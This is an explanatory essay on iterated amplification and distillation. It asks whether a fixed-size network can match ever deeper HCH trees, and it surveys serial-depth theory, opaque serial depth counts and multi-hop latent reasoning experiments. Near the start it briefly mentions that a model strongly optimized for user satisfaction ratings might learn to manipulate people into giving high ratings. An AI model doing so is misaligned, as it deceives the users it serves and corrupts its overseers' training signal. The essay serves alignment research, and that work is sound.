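# Whether each round of iterated distillation has to compress only one level of amplification

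## Iterated amplification and what one distillation round does

Iterated amplification is a method for training an AI model on questions that are too hard for any one person to answer or grade. A person splits a hard question into smaller ones, puts those to copies of the current model, and combines the replies into an answer. The developers then train the model to give that answer directly, and the person repeats the process with the improved model. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed the method at OpenAI in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* and tried it on small algorithmic puzzles.

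Iterated amplification is meant for tasks that lack a training signal. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label a photograph or judge a stretch of driving, but nobody can evaluate the design of a city's transit system this way, because it involves more material than one person can take in and the results take years to show. Developers could instead use a measure that is easy to collect, such as users' reported satisfaction, but a model strongly optimized for that measure might learn to manipulate people into giving high ratings.

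A person can still say which smaller questions would help. To compare two transit designs, for example, they could ask which serves riders better, which costs less, and what could go wrong with each. The question about cost splits into construction, upkeep and disruption, and the one about construction splits into finding comparable projects and working out how this one differs. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), a plain-language account of the method, lists two assumptions, that people can break a piece of a task into clear smaller parts and that they can do very small tasks themselves.

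### Amplification and distillation

In amplification, a person H answers a question Q with help from a model X. H asks X a fixed number of subquestions, one at a time so that each can depend on the earlier replies, and then gives a final answer A. Christiano and colleagues write Amplify^H(X) for the system made up of H and the copies of X.

In the distillation step that follows, the developers collect pairs of questions (Q) and final answers (A) from the amplified system and train X to predict A from Q. The pairs don't include the subquestions or their replies. A second model, H′, learns from those to imitate H's part of the work, so that a person doesn't have to take part in every training question. X has to get from Q to A on its own, in one quick answer, by whatever internal method training finds. Christiano and colleagues expect that method to be quite different from the way H split the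 question. They consider this an advantage, since solving the pieces separately is often less efficient than treating the problem as a whole.

A round is one amplification followed by one distillation. Game-playing programs such as AlphaZero use a similar cycle, in which a search improves on the network's moves and the network then learns to predict the search's choices. In those programs, the rules of the game determine who won. Iterated amplification has no such outside score, and the only standard for a good answer is the one implicit in how H splits questions and combines replies.

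### The tree that the rounds imitate

Let A(0) be a model that copies what H would answer with no help at all, and let A(n) be the model after n rounds. Every round applies the same rule:

A(n+1) = Distill(Amplify(H, A(n)))

Suppose that distillation is perfect, so that the new model gives exactly the answers of the amplified system. If "=" now means "gives the same answers as", three rounds unroll like this:

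A(1) = Amplify(H, A(0))

A(2) = Amplify(H, A(1)) = Amplify(H, Amplify(H, A(0)))

A(3) = Amplify(H, A(2)) = Amplify(H, Amplify(H, Amplify(H, A(0))))

If A(3) is given the transit question, its answer should match that of a person who asked three helpers about usefulness, cost and risk. The helper on cost would ask three more about construction, upkeep and disruption, and the helper on construction would ask three more about topics such as comparable projects. Those last helpers would answer unaided. Each layer of question-splitting in this tree is a level, and the tree's recursion depth is the number of levels between the top question and the questions that H answers without help. Each round adds one level, so A(n) is meant to answer as a tree of depth n would. In practice the match is inexact because distillation loses some accuracy.

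In the 2018 system, X began with random answers that were no help to H. H therefore worked alone at first, and X learned to copy the simple answers H could give. This first stretch of training produced A(0).

If the rounds went on forever, the tree would have no bottom. Paul Christiano named this ideal HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH, a person can consult copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, and so on. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes HCH as the fixed point of amplification, meaning that amplification leaves it unchanged, since a person with an endless tree of helpers gains nothing from one more level. HCH is also of interest for safety because a tree made up entirely of people might be expected to answer as people would want, though Hubinger grants that some of them could follow a bad policy by accident or on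 purpose.

Nobody can build HCH. Hubinger points out that reaching it would take infinite training data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time. A commenter on Christiano's LessWrong post about HCH made a narrower version of this point. The commenter defined a series of approximations in which level 0 is a learned prediction of the person and each later level is a learned prediction built on the level before. Each level needs its own training process, so reaching the limit would take infinitely many. After n rounds, developers could have only an approximation to HCH cut off at depth n.

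### What the tree costs and what a round costs

H could in principle skip distillation and work through the tree by hand, or have copies of A(0) do it, but the effort grows exponentially with the tree's depth. If every question splits into three, a tree ten levels deep has 3^10 = 59,049 questions at the bottom and 88,573 in total, all for a single answer at the top. OpenAI gives the same reason for not assembling the pieces manually, even in its toy puzzles.

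In each round, each training answer takes three calls to the current model, A(n), no matter how many levels came before, because A(n) already replaces those levels.

| Recursion depth | Questions at the bottom | Questions in the whole tree | Rounds starting from A(0) | Model calls per training answer in each round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 27 | 40 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 88,573 | 10 | 3 |
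| 20 | 3,486,784,401 | 5,230,176,601 | 20 | 3 |

Working out a depth-10 tree for each of 10,000 training questions would mean answering about 886 million questions. Ten rounds of distillation, each with 10,000 training questions, would take 300,000 model calls, and H (or H′) would split a question and combine the replies 100,000 times. Training the model takes additional computation. But adding a level now adds one round, whereas adding a level to the full trees would triple the number of questions to answer. In the 2018 experiments, an amplified answer took between 3 and 10 calls to each of X and H′, and the whole procedure needed about twice as much computation per question as ordinary training on correct answers.

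The saving also applies when the model is used. After ten rounds, the model is supposed to produce in one quick answer what the tree would need 88,573 quick answers to produce.

### Steps that have to wait for one another

How much of a tree fits into one quick answer depends on how many of its questions must be answered in sequence, as well as on how many there are. Sixty-four volunteers can count sixty-four ballot boxes in the time that one volunteer needs for one box. They can then add the totals in pairs, add the results in pairs, and so on, which takes only six more steps. But in a treasure hunt with sixty-four notes, each giving the hiding place of the next, sixty-four players who follow the notes finish no sooner than one, because nobody knows where to look for note 40 until someone has read note 39.

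The serial depth of a computation is the length of the longest chain of steps that must happen one after another. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) define this precisely for neural networks in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They write the computation as a circuit of simple operations, each with at most two inputs, and count the longest path from input to output. Many circuits can compute the same function, so they use the shallowest one of reasonable size. Without the size limit, an astronomically large lookup table would make almost anything look shallow. By their count, a toy network with one input, one output and two hidden layers of four units has a depth of at most nine.

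Current language models are mostly transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer takes in long lists of numbers, does a huge number of multiplications and additions in parallel, and passes the results to the layer above. A forward pass is one run from the bottom of the stack to the top, and it yields one token, which is a word or part of a word. A wider layer can do more independent work at once, such as counting more ballot boxes. It helps little with a treasure hunt, where each clue depends on the last, because information only moves upward during a pass and the number of layers limits how long the chain of steps can be. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) measured depth in a similar way across models with public weights in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* and found that it closely follows the number of layers, with a few exceptions.

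A model can get past this limit by writing intermediate steps in a chain of thought and reading them back, so that the result of one pass enters the next at the bottom layer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues observe that a transformer has no other way to send information from its later layers back to its earlier ones. According to Sheffield and colleagues, developers have added computational depth through longer written reasoning, while the depth of a single pass has grown slowly. A distilled model that answers without written steps lacks this added depth.

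Recursion depth and serial depth are easy to confuse, but they can differ a great deal. In one of the 2018 puzzles, X sees a table that sends each of 64 items to another item, and has to say where a given item ends up after k moves. H asks where half the moves lead, then where the other half lead from there, and adds one move at the end if k is odd. For 63 moves, H halves to 31, 15, 7 and then 3, which H can handle without help, so the recursion depth is only four. But H can't ask the second subquestion until the first is answered, so carrying out the tree as written takes 63 lookups in a row.

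The three transit questions are different because H can send them all out at once, so each new level lengthens the chain by a fixed amount. If each of three subquestions depends on the answer to the one before, a new level triples the chain's length. Amplification allows both patterns. Christiano and colleagues list being able to run copies of X one after another as an advantage over teams of people, because many tasks are hard to do in parallel. These lengths describe the tree's own procedure, and some other procedure might reach the same answers by a shorter chain.

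### One network or a succession of networks

Christiano and colleagues trained one network X throughout, although the notation A(0), A(1), A(2) suggests a series of separate models and the rule would allow each to be larger than the last. X had six layers to process the table or graph, three more to process the question in relation to it, and a small component at the end to produce the answer. Recording H's decisions, training H′, generating answers and training X all ran in parallel, so a "round" was one stretch of a continuous process. The helper that answered subquestions was in effect a slightly older copy of X. It used a running average of X's recent weights, taken over about 1,000 batches of training data, because early trials suggested that this kept training more stable.

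Whether the rounds train a single network or a succession of networks matters a good deal. If each new network had a few more layers than the last, depth would grow along with the tree, and there would be little left to dispute, at least for trees like the transit one. With a single network, training changes the weights but not the number of layers. Sheffield and colleagues likewise say that training a model to fold several steps of written reasoning into one pass doesn't make the pass any deeper.

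Christiano and colleagues emphasise that when their method generates training data, "only a single step of decomposition is performed in each iteration". This suggests that a network of fixed size might keep up indefinitely, because it would only have to absorb one new level per round. Another possibility is that by round n, the network's fixed stack of layers must fit all the serial computation that the answers of a depth-n tree require, however small the last step of training was.

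## The argument and its premises

The case for a fixed-size network has five steps. They come from a research paper, a project proposal and a comment thread, and together they run like this:

1. In every round, the training answers come from a person who splits each question once, puts the pieces to the current model, and combines the replies.
2. Splitting a question once and combining the replies is a shallow piece of work, as shallow in round 20 as in round 1.
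3. The current model already answers the pieces well, because the previous round trained it to.
4. Each round therefore asks the network to learn only a small addition to what it can already do.
5. A network of fixed size can therefore reach any recursion depth, given enough rounds.

All of this assumes that H can find a useful way to split every question. The introductory blog post *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* discusses this assumption as the Factored Cognition Hypothesis, and notes that if it fails at a single jump in difficulty, progress might stop at that level. The tree itself would then fail, whatever network the developers trained to imitate it. The question here is what happens when H splits questions well and the tree's answers are good.

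### Where the steps come from

Step 1 is in the 2018 paper. Christiano and colleagues compare their method with recursive architectures, which are networks that call themselves on parts of a problem, and remark that each iteration of their method performs one step of decomposition. Their X is not recursive, and they split problems only to produce training data. They draw no conclusion from this about how many layers X needs.

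They also come close to stating step 4. They describe the amplified system as only "modestly smarter" than X alone at any moment, so X is always learning from something slightly ahead of it. The gap can be small because the helpers only have to be of some use. If ten copies of X together do 10% better than one copy, X can already learn from them.

Step 3 is part of OpenAI's plain-language account, in which people break slightly larger tasks into pieces that the systems from the previous step can solve, and the solutions become training data for a system that solves the larger tasks directly. Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019) put this more formally in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*. They sort tasks into classes T0, T1, T2 and so on, each harder than the one before. A model learns to solve tasks in T0 from worked solutions. It also learns from human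 demonstrations how to split a task in class Tn into finitely many tasks in class Tn−1 and how to combine the results. Evans et al. compare learning T0 to the base case of a recursive algorithm, and learning to split tasks and combine results to the recursive step.

The comparison to a recursive algorithm fits the amplified system. A recursive algorithm calls itself, and each call gets its own running time, but a distilled model has to answer in one forward pass and can't call anything.

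Step 5 appears most plainly in a discussion on LessWrong. Issa Rice had asked how recursive approaches to AI alignment differ, and suggested that iterated amplification limits the recursion to one step. A commenter answered that training always teaches the agent one more step of recursion than it already performs, so repetition eventually gets it to any depth. Liam Donovan asked whether this was "necessarily true" for forms of amplification that don't delegate subquestions. Rohin Shah replied that "depth" only applies to the standard tree version. With other versions, he wrote, the end point depends on the initial agent and on how good the amplification and distillation procedures are.

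Donovan then offered a more careful formulation. He had the impression, which he said might be incorrect, that the agent at step x has the same capabilities as an HCH tree of depth x "if the underlying learning system is arbitrarily capable". Shah said this sounded right to him.

Donovan's condition is what the five steps leave out. An arbitrarily capable learner can reproduce any answers by stipulation, so it never runs out of layers. A theorem in *Beyond Self-Consistency* (2026) has the same character. The setting is a model that answers a question and then revises its answer several times, and whose developers train it to give the revised answer straight away. If μ₀ is the initial model's distribution over first answers and T is the effect of one revision, then exact distillation gives

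μₙ = μ₀Tⁿ

so that after n rounds the model's first answer is distributed like the initial model's answer after n revisions. The equation describes outputs only. It holds because the theorem assumes exact copying, and it leaves open whether a particular network could hold the result. The same paper notes that the training objective used in practice isn't an exact copy of this kind.

### Three meanings of "one level at a time"

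The phrase can refer to the work needed to produce a training answer, to the change between rounds in the target function (the full map from questions to answers that the model has to reproduce in a given round), or to the serial depth of that whole function. The five steps are persuasive partly because the meaning of the phrase changes from the first to the third.

Producing each training answer takes only one level of work, because the current model stands in for all the levels below. H's own work can also be learned from relatively few examples. In the 2018 experiments, a hand-coded program stood in for the person, and between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to it were enough for each puzzle, while ordinary training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. Christiano and colleagues expect more realistic tasks to need many more demonstrations, but they expect that splitting questions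 will usually remain easier to learn than solving them.

How much the target function changes between rounds is an empirical matter that depends on which questions the developers include. In the 2018 puzzle about following a table for k moves, the hardest level covers k from 32 to 63, more than half of all the values of k. But Christiano and colleagues gave each of five size ranges an equal share of the questions instead of drawing k evenly, so the hardest level made up a fifth of them. Either way, a new level makes a whole block of questions answerable, so the change is not marginal. The change shrinks in other settings. In *Beyond Self-Consistency*, repeated revision approaches a limit, and near that limit another round adds almost nothing.

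How hard a change in the answers is to learn also doesn't depend only on its size. *ReSAIL* (2026) is about AI agents that repeatedly train on their own behaviour. During training, the agent gets extra information that it won't have later, and it learns to act the same way without it. Performance can collapse over repeated cycles. The researchers reduced the collapse by choosing more carefully which steps to train on and by preserving what earlier cycles had taught. Since a better training procedure helped, at least part of the problem was in the learning rather than the network's size. So a failed round doesn't by itself show that the network isn't deep enough.

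The serial depth of the whole target function determines whether the answers fit into one forward pass, and nothing in the first three steps limits that depth to one level. In round 7, the network has to map a question directly to the answer of a seven-level tree. The finished model can't consult a copy of the previous model when it is in use. It has to answer the pieces of the question itself, either as the previous model did or by a method that works as well, before it can combine the answers.

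Step 3 makes this easy to miss, because the network does already answer the pieces. But it may use all its layers to do so, and then the subanswers are ready only at the top of the stack, with no layers left to combine them. Suppose a clerk needs a full eight-hour shift to work out one branch's yearly profit. Two clerks can work out the profits of two branches in parallel, and comparing them takes another ten minutes. For one clerk to produce the comparison within a single shift, the clerk would first have to find a faster way to work out a profit.

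The *Guide* makes nearly the same point about running time. In each distillation, the model learns to predict a system that thinks for much longer than it does. The model can therefore improve only as far as better algorithms can solve the same problems in less time. The *Guide* considers such algorithms likely for many tasks but not all.

### The missing induction step

The five steps have the form of a proof by induction. Such a proof shows that something holds for 0, and that if it holds for n, it also holds for n + 1. For a network with L layers, the two parts would be:

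- A(0) fits in L layers.
- If A(n) fits in L layers, then H combined with A(n) also fits in L layers.

The argument never states the second part, and the premises don't supply it. They support something weaker. Let D(n) be the smallest number of layers in which a network can reproduce the answers of a depth-n tree, and let s be the number of layers needed for splitting a question and combining the replies. If H can send out all the subquestions at once, and the network is wide enough to work on them side by side, then

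D(n+1) ≤ D(n) + s

If H asks k subquestions and each has to wait for the answer to the one before, stacking gives only

D(n+1) ≤ k × D(n) + s

The conclusion in step 5 requires D(n) ≤ L for every n. Both inequalities give upper bounds on D(n) that rise with each round, so they can't establish this. They don't refute it either, because D(n) may be far below its upper bound. Theorems on fixed-depth networks settle the question for some tasks, but the five steps don't use them.

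A defender might object that the size of the compression is the same in every round. Suppose the network has 12 layers and H's splitting and combining is equivalent to two more. In round 1 and in round 20, training then has to compress a 14-layer computation into a 12-layer student. If it can do this once, the defender would argue, it should be able to do it every time.

But each round of compression uses up spare capacity. Someone who repeatedly adds a page to a file and compresses it may save a little space each time, but can't keep the file the same size forever unless the new pages mostly repeat the old ones. Similarly, an early model's 12 layers probably have a good deal of spare capacity, but a later model's 12 layers may have none.

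*LoOPSD* (2026) describes a present-day method of this kind. It creates a deeper teacher by running some of a language model's layers more than once, then trains the model at its normal depth to match that teacher. The next round searches for a useful loop in the improved model. The rounds continue until validation tests find no loop that helps, or until they reach a preset limit. Finding no useful loop wouldn't prove that the layers had no capacity left, since repeating layers might have stopped being a good way to improve the model. But the developers don't assume that another round will always be worthwhile.

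If the five steps were valid as they stand, step 5 would imply that a network of fixed size could eventually play perfect chess in one forward pass. Suppose H judges a position by listing the legal moves, asking a copy of the model to judge the position after each one, and picking the best. H does the same simple task at every level, except at the bottom of the tree, where H only has to recognise a finished game. A tree of depth n then finds every win that a player can force within n moves, counting both sides' moves, and a deep enough tree plays perfectly. The *Guide* uses the same example and concludes that an HCH tree can play perfectly while a model trained by iterated amplification can't. The claim about the trained model hasn't been proved for a board of ordinary size, since a compact rule for perfect play might exist, but splitting the problem one move at a time gives no reason to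 expect one.

### A ledger for twelve layers

Suppose each level of amplification uses its own layers of the network, and training never shortens the earlier work. The network has 12 layers. H's part takes two at each level, and the unaided answers at the bottom take few enough to leave out of the count. The table shows how many layers the network would need after each round.

| Round | All subquestions go out at once | The second of two subquestions waits for the first |
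|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 14 |
| 4 | 8 | 30 |
| 5 | 10 | 62 |
| 6 | 12 | 126 |
| 7 | 14 | 254 |

When the two subquestions can be answered in parallel, the first six rounds use all 12 of the network's layers. Round 7 adds two layers, like every other round, which brings the total to 14, though its training answers take no more computation to produce than before. To learn this round, the network has to compute what it learned in the first six in fewer layers. When one subquestion has to wait for the other, the network already has too few layers in round 3.

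These figures are too optimistic about the network in two ways. First, training does not reward leaving layers free for later rounds. After round 1, the one level of work may be spread over all 12 layers, in which case round 2 would already require some rearrangement. Second, the table leaves out width. With three subquestions per question, a stacked six-level tree needs room for 3^6 = 729 unaided answers side by side at the bottom.

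For trees like this, a network may well run out of width before depth. A hundred-layer network has room for 50 stacked levels at two layers each, but a tree that deep, with three subquestions per question, has about 7 × 10^23 questions at the bottom. No network could answer each of those separately, even in parallel. Depth is the tighter limit for chains, where H asks one subquestion at a time and needs its answer before continuing.

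### Whether the network has to stack the levels

The defender's best reply is that networks can use other methods. The table shows what following the tree requires, and Christiano and colleagues never expected X to do that. Their own puzzle supports this reply. Following the tree for 63 moves takes 63 lookups in a row, and X has nine layers, so at one lookup per layer it could have done only nine. X learned the puzzle anyway, so it must have learned a shortcut, a shallow computation that gives the same answers as a deep one.

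This reply is enough to refute the claim that a 12-layer network must fail in round 7, but defending step 5 requires much more to be true.

For every depth the developers want to reach, there has to be a shallow method that fits the same fixed stack of layers. The method can be wrong on some questions, but it has to be right on more than the ones people care about, because the next round will also put H's subquestions to the model. Christiano and colleagues point out that the training questions have to cover those subquestions as well. One easy case is a task whose answers stop changing as the tree gets deeper. If no question needs more than eight levels, every deeper tree gives the same answers as the tree of depth 8, so a network that can reproduce that tree's answers can reproduce the answers of all the deeper ones.

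Training also has to find the method. Even if a suitable set of weights exists, gradual adjustment from the previous round's weights may not reach it when the training data contains only questions and final answers.

The argument also requires errors to stay small. Christiano and colleagues found that the amplified system was slightly less accurate on questions of depth d + 1 than X was on questions of depth d, because each answer needs several correct subanswers. Suppose that X gets 99% of the subquestions right, that each answer depends on three of them, and that the mistakes are independent. The amplified system then gets 97% right. Even if distillation copied it perfectly, accuracy would fall to 91% at the next level and 76% at the one after, unless training kept correcting the lower levels.

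This reply is also in tension with step 4. While the network has layers to spare, it can add a little to what it already does, and each round is a small step. Once the layers are full, it can learn the next level only by replacing its way of computing the earlier ones. The new answers may still differ little from the old, but the change inside the network could be large, and "one more shallow step" no longer describes what it has to learn. A defender can avoid this by supposing that training keeps finding small savings, so that two layers are always free for the next level. That might happen on some tasks, but it would depend on those tasks and on training, and wouldn't follow from splitting each question only once.

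Developers may not need step 5 in full. A tree ten levels deep already contains tens of thousands of questions, and a model that matched it would be valuable even if developers could not reach round 40. They can build such a model if their existing network can represent the ten-level tree's answers and training can teach it to produce them.

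## How much serial computation one forward pass can hold

Whether a network can reproduce the answers of a ten-level tree depends partly on how many dependent steps it can perform in one forward pass. Complexity theory limits this number for every transformer, however it was trained, but doesn't give a usable figure. Experiments give figures for particular models and tasks.

### The limit in theory

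Complexity theorists use circuits in which each gate takes in some bits and outputs one. Depth is again the length of the longest path from an input to the output, and size is the number of gates. Each circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so a method for inputs of every length is a family of circuits, one for each length n.

TC0 is the class of problems that such a family can solve if its depth stays the same for all n and its size grows no faster than a fixed power of n. The circuits may use majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. These gates allow the circuits to count in very few steps. Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers*, define TC0 alongside two related classes, AC0 and NC1. AC0 is a subset of TC0, which is a subset of NC1.

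| Class | Depth for inputs of length n | Gates | Example of a problem in the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Constant | AND, OR and NOT; any number of inputs | Adding two n-digit numbers |
| TC0 | Constant | The same, plus majority | Telling whether most of n bits are 1 |
| NC1 | Grows with log n | AND, OR and NOT; at most two inputs | Finding the order of five cards after n given shuffles |

A circuit can add numbers of any length in the same few steps, because it can check every position in parallel for an incoming carry. Addition looks serial, however, because a carry can travel from the last digit to the first, and Yuan and colleagues list multi-digit addition among the things that a fixed-depth transformer can't do.

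William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a transformer's forward pass stays inside TC0. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) lists the theorem's three conditions: the number of layers is fixed, the context is no longer than a fixed power of the input length n, and the network calculates with numbers of roughly log n bits. For an input of a million tokens, log n is about 20 bits. Without the limit on precision, a single number with endless digits could hold unlimited information. If the precision stays constant as inputs grow, a forward pass stays inside AC0, which is a tighter limit.

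Circuits with majority gates can carry out all of a layer's operations in constant depth, even when a sum has very many terms, so a fixed number of layers also needs only constant depth. He and colleagues extend the result to any procedure that runs the model a constant number of times. To get past this limit, the model has to write a chain of thought that grows longer with the input.

The theorem covers every setting of the weights, so distillation can't take a fixed network's immediate answers outside TC0. Showing that the card-shuffling problem is out of reach requires a further assumption, that TC0 is strictly smaller than NC1. The known relationship that Yuan and colleagues list allows the two to be equal.

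### Why the theorem gives no number for a real model

"Constant depth" can mean two layers or two million. The theorem therefore implies that a given network must eventually fail on any problem outside TC0 as inputs grow, but it doesn't specify the length at which this happens. Every real model has a maximum input length, so it has only finitely many possible inputs, and a large enough lookup table could answer them all in a few steps. The theorem is thus more relevant to whether a fixed network can reach any recursion depth than to whether it can match one particular ten-level tree.

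Some theorems do contain explicit numbers, but these can be far from practical. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, works through one by Chen, Peng and Wu. It concerns a task in which a transformer with L layers has to apply L functions one after another. Let B be the number of attention heads in a layer, times the size of each head, times the bits of precision. The theorem guarantees failure once the prompt is at least n* tokens long, where

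n* = B^(2^(4L))

Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, has 28 layers, and its B is 57,344. The guarantee therefore starts at a prompt length with more than 10^34 digits. The prompts in Kurtulush's experiments had hundreds or thousands of tokens. The theorem doesn't rule anything out at those lengths, although the model may still fail.

### Counting the operations in a network

A more direct approach is to count the serial steps in a real network. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through an interpretable intermediate step, such as a written word. In an ordinary transformer, every token counts as such a step, so the opaque serial depth is the depth of one forward pass.

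Their toy network with two hidden layers of four units shows how to count serial operations. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the input by a weight and then applies a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, which makes two operations in a row. Each unit in the second layer multiplies four incoming numbers by weights, adds the products in pairs, adds the two sums, and applies the same function, which makes four more. The output unit multiplies and adds in the same way but doesn't apply the function, which makes three. The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

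For Google's Gemma 3 models, the same method gives these upper bounds at the longest input each model accepts:

| Model | Upper bound on depth |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest, but only 2.6 times the depth. Input length makes little difference, since doubling it adds only 20 operations to the 27B model's chain.

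A bound of 4,490 doesn't mean that the smallest model could follow a treasure hunt with 4,490 notes. The unit is one multiplication, one addition or something equally small, and recalling a single fact may take many layers of these. Sheffield and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer under a slightly different counting rule:

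depth ≈ layers × (4 × log₂ width + log₂ input length + 17)

Width here is how many numbers the network keeps for each token, and both logarithms are rounded up. With 100 layers, a width of 8,192 and an input of 131,072 tokens, each layer contributes 52 + 17 + 17 = 86 operations, for a total of 8,600. Most of the 86 come from adding up long lists in pairs. Doubling the width would add 400 operations to the total, but the number of layers would stay the same, and so would the number of times one layer can build on another's result.

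The figures are also only upper bounds, because finding the shallowest equivalent circuit is generally intractable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote a program to automate the count, and it gives 5,728 for the 1B model, compared with 4,490 by hand, because it misses some ways to combine operations. A high count can also come from parts of the network that do little computation. Redwood Research attributes the high count of one open model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to long sequences of operations that each take very little compute, and calls this a flaw in the definition. The count is useful for comparing designs and for ruling out chains longer than the bound, but finding out how many steps of a task fit into a pass takes an experiment.

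### Small networks trained on one serial task

He and colleagues trained small transformers on a version of the card-shuffling problem. The input is a list of n operations drawn at random from the group A5, which consists of the 60 rearrangements of five objects that can be made with an even number of swaps. The network has to output the single operation with the same effect as the whole list. The order of the operations matters, and a random guess is right one time in 60.

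Some networks learned to write down the running result after each operation, and they were right every time, even with 128 operations. When the researchers replaced the written chain with filler text, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about what guessing would give. Other networks had to answer without a chain, although they saw the correct running result at every position in training. The researchers measured how far into the list of operations these networks still had the right running result.

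| Layers | Operations tracked in one pass |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 8 |
| 4 | About 30 |
| 8 | About 110 |

For the two-layer network, the figure stayed near 8 however long the list was, so a forward pass has a measurable limit on this task. Between two and eight layers, the limit grows roughly with the square of the number of layers, though three measurements are too few to extrapolate from.

He and colleagues describe the limit as a number of sequential steps. That is a little misleading, because the operations don't have to run one at a time. Neighbouring operations can be combined in pairs, then the results paired again, so 110 operations need only seven rounds. The eight-layer network may be doing something similar. A task whose steps can't be grouped this way could exhaust the same eight layers after far fewer steps.

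Two other results suggest that networks can fail before they reach the limit of their depth. When the researchers trained networks to write only every second running result, or fewer, accuracy never rose above guessing. Yet a four-layer network without a chain could track about 30 operations, so four layers should have been more than enough to combine two in one pass. The researchers also tried another set of 60 operations, for which a shallow circuit is known to exist. On lists of 128, the networks without a chain reached only 25%, and He and colleagues conclude that training did not find the circuit.

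### Language models that answer immediately

Kurtulush tested three open models on school mathematics, comparing immediate answers with answers after written reasoning. The models were Qwen-2.5 with 7 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1 with 8 billion. On GSM8K, a set of word problems that mostly take several calculations, the best of them, the larger Qwen, got 39.9% right immediately and 93.8% with written steps. The gap depended strongly on the number of calculations a problem needed:

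| Calculations | Number of problems | Right immediately | Right with written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 54.2% | 97.9% |
| 2–3 | 444 | 53.8% | 94.8% |
| 4–6 | 294 | 18.0% | 91.5% |
| 7 or more | 14 | 7.1% | 92.9% |

The last row is one correct answer out of 14, so the drop between three calculations and four is better evidence. Accuracy didn't fall between the first row and the second, as it should have if each extra calculation only added another chance of error. The pattern looks more like a limit on how much calculation fits in one forward pass, although longer problems may also be harder in other ways. On MATH, a set of competition problems, immediate accuracy fell more gradually, from 45.5% on the simplest problems to 15.4% on those with the most equations.

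Kurtulush acknowledges that a model writing out its reasoning gets more total computation as well as more serial steps, so we can't tell from the experiment which of the two the model lacked when it answered immediately. The immediate answers also weren't strictly limited to one forward pass, since the model could write up to 32 tokens on GSM8K. That is enough for a number and a few words, but not for much working.

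He et al. ran a different test on models trained to reason at length. They let each model finish its chain of thought, replaced the chain with filler, and made the model answer immediately. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the accuracy of four models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters fell by 52 to 60 percentage points, to between 13% and 33%. The largest, Qwen3-32B, lost 82 points on the 2024 AIME, a US high-school math competition. These models had learned to rely on written reasoning, so some of the loss may come from the unfamiliarity of answering without it.

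The researchers also gave Qwen3 models the A5 task in words, as a series of rotations of an object. Without a chain of thought, no model scored above 3%, even with only four rotations. But the models did just as badly on the two other sets of operations, for which shallow circuits exist. Their failure on A5 therefore can't be attributed to the task's serial nature, although He and colleagues present it as consistent with their theorems. A four-layer network trained only on this task does far better than a 32-billion-parameter language model, which shows how much the result depends on training.

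### Questions that need several facts in a row

A question with several "hops" more closely resembles the trees in iterated amplification, because each lookup depends on the result of the previous one. An example is "What element has the atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died?" In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Ryan Greenblatt built such questions from facts that models have already learned, such as ages at death, Nobel Prize winners and the order in which US states joined the union. The models had to answer without writing any reasoning.

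| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

With four hops, every model scored at or near chance. The results for Gemini 3 Pro, Google's leading model in late 2025, may be wrong because its reasoning can't be switched off. Greenblatt started the model's answer for it and counted any response that included reasoning as wrong, but there is a small chance that some reasoning went unreported.

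The figures for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro were measured with filler, the numbers from 1 to 300, placed after the question. Without it, Gemini 3 Pro got 46% of the two-hop and 18% of the three-hop questions right. Filler gives the network more positions to work on in parallel, but it doesn't lengthen the longest path through the layers. Since filler raised Gemini's three-hop score from 18% to 34%, the network must already have had enough layers to answer the additional questions. A low score without filler is therefore poor evidence that a network has too few layers.

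Greenblatt found a smaller effect in mathematics, using 907 mostly easy competition problems. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of them when answering immediately, and 51% with filler or with the problem repeated several times. It solved about half of the problems that would take a typical AIME participant three or four minutes. That is a lot of mathematics to do without writing anything down, but human solving time only roughly indicates the number of serial steps, since a network may recognise in one step what takes a person several.

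### Telling recall apart from serial computation

A model can answer a two-hop question without finding the intermediate fact. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of a question about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. If "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" often appear together in the training text, a model may answer correctly without working out the year. They therefore left out questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training.

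Inventing the facts also rules out memorized answers. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) taught models made-up facts and then asked questions that required combining two facts. Without written reasoning, models failed when both facts were invented but could succeed when one was a real fact from their original training. Since both kinds of question have two hops, the number of serial steps can't explain the difference. How a model learned a fact seems to affect whether it can use that fact in the middle of a forward pass.

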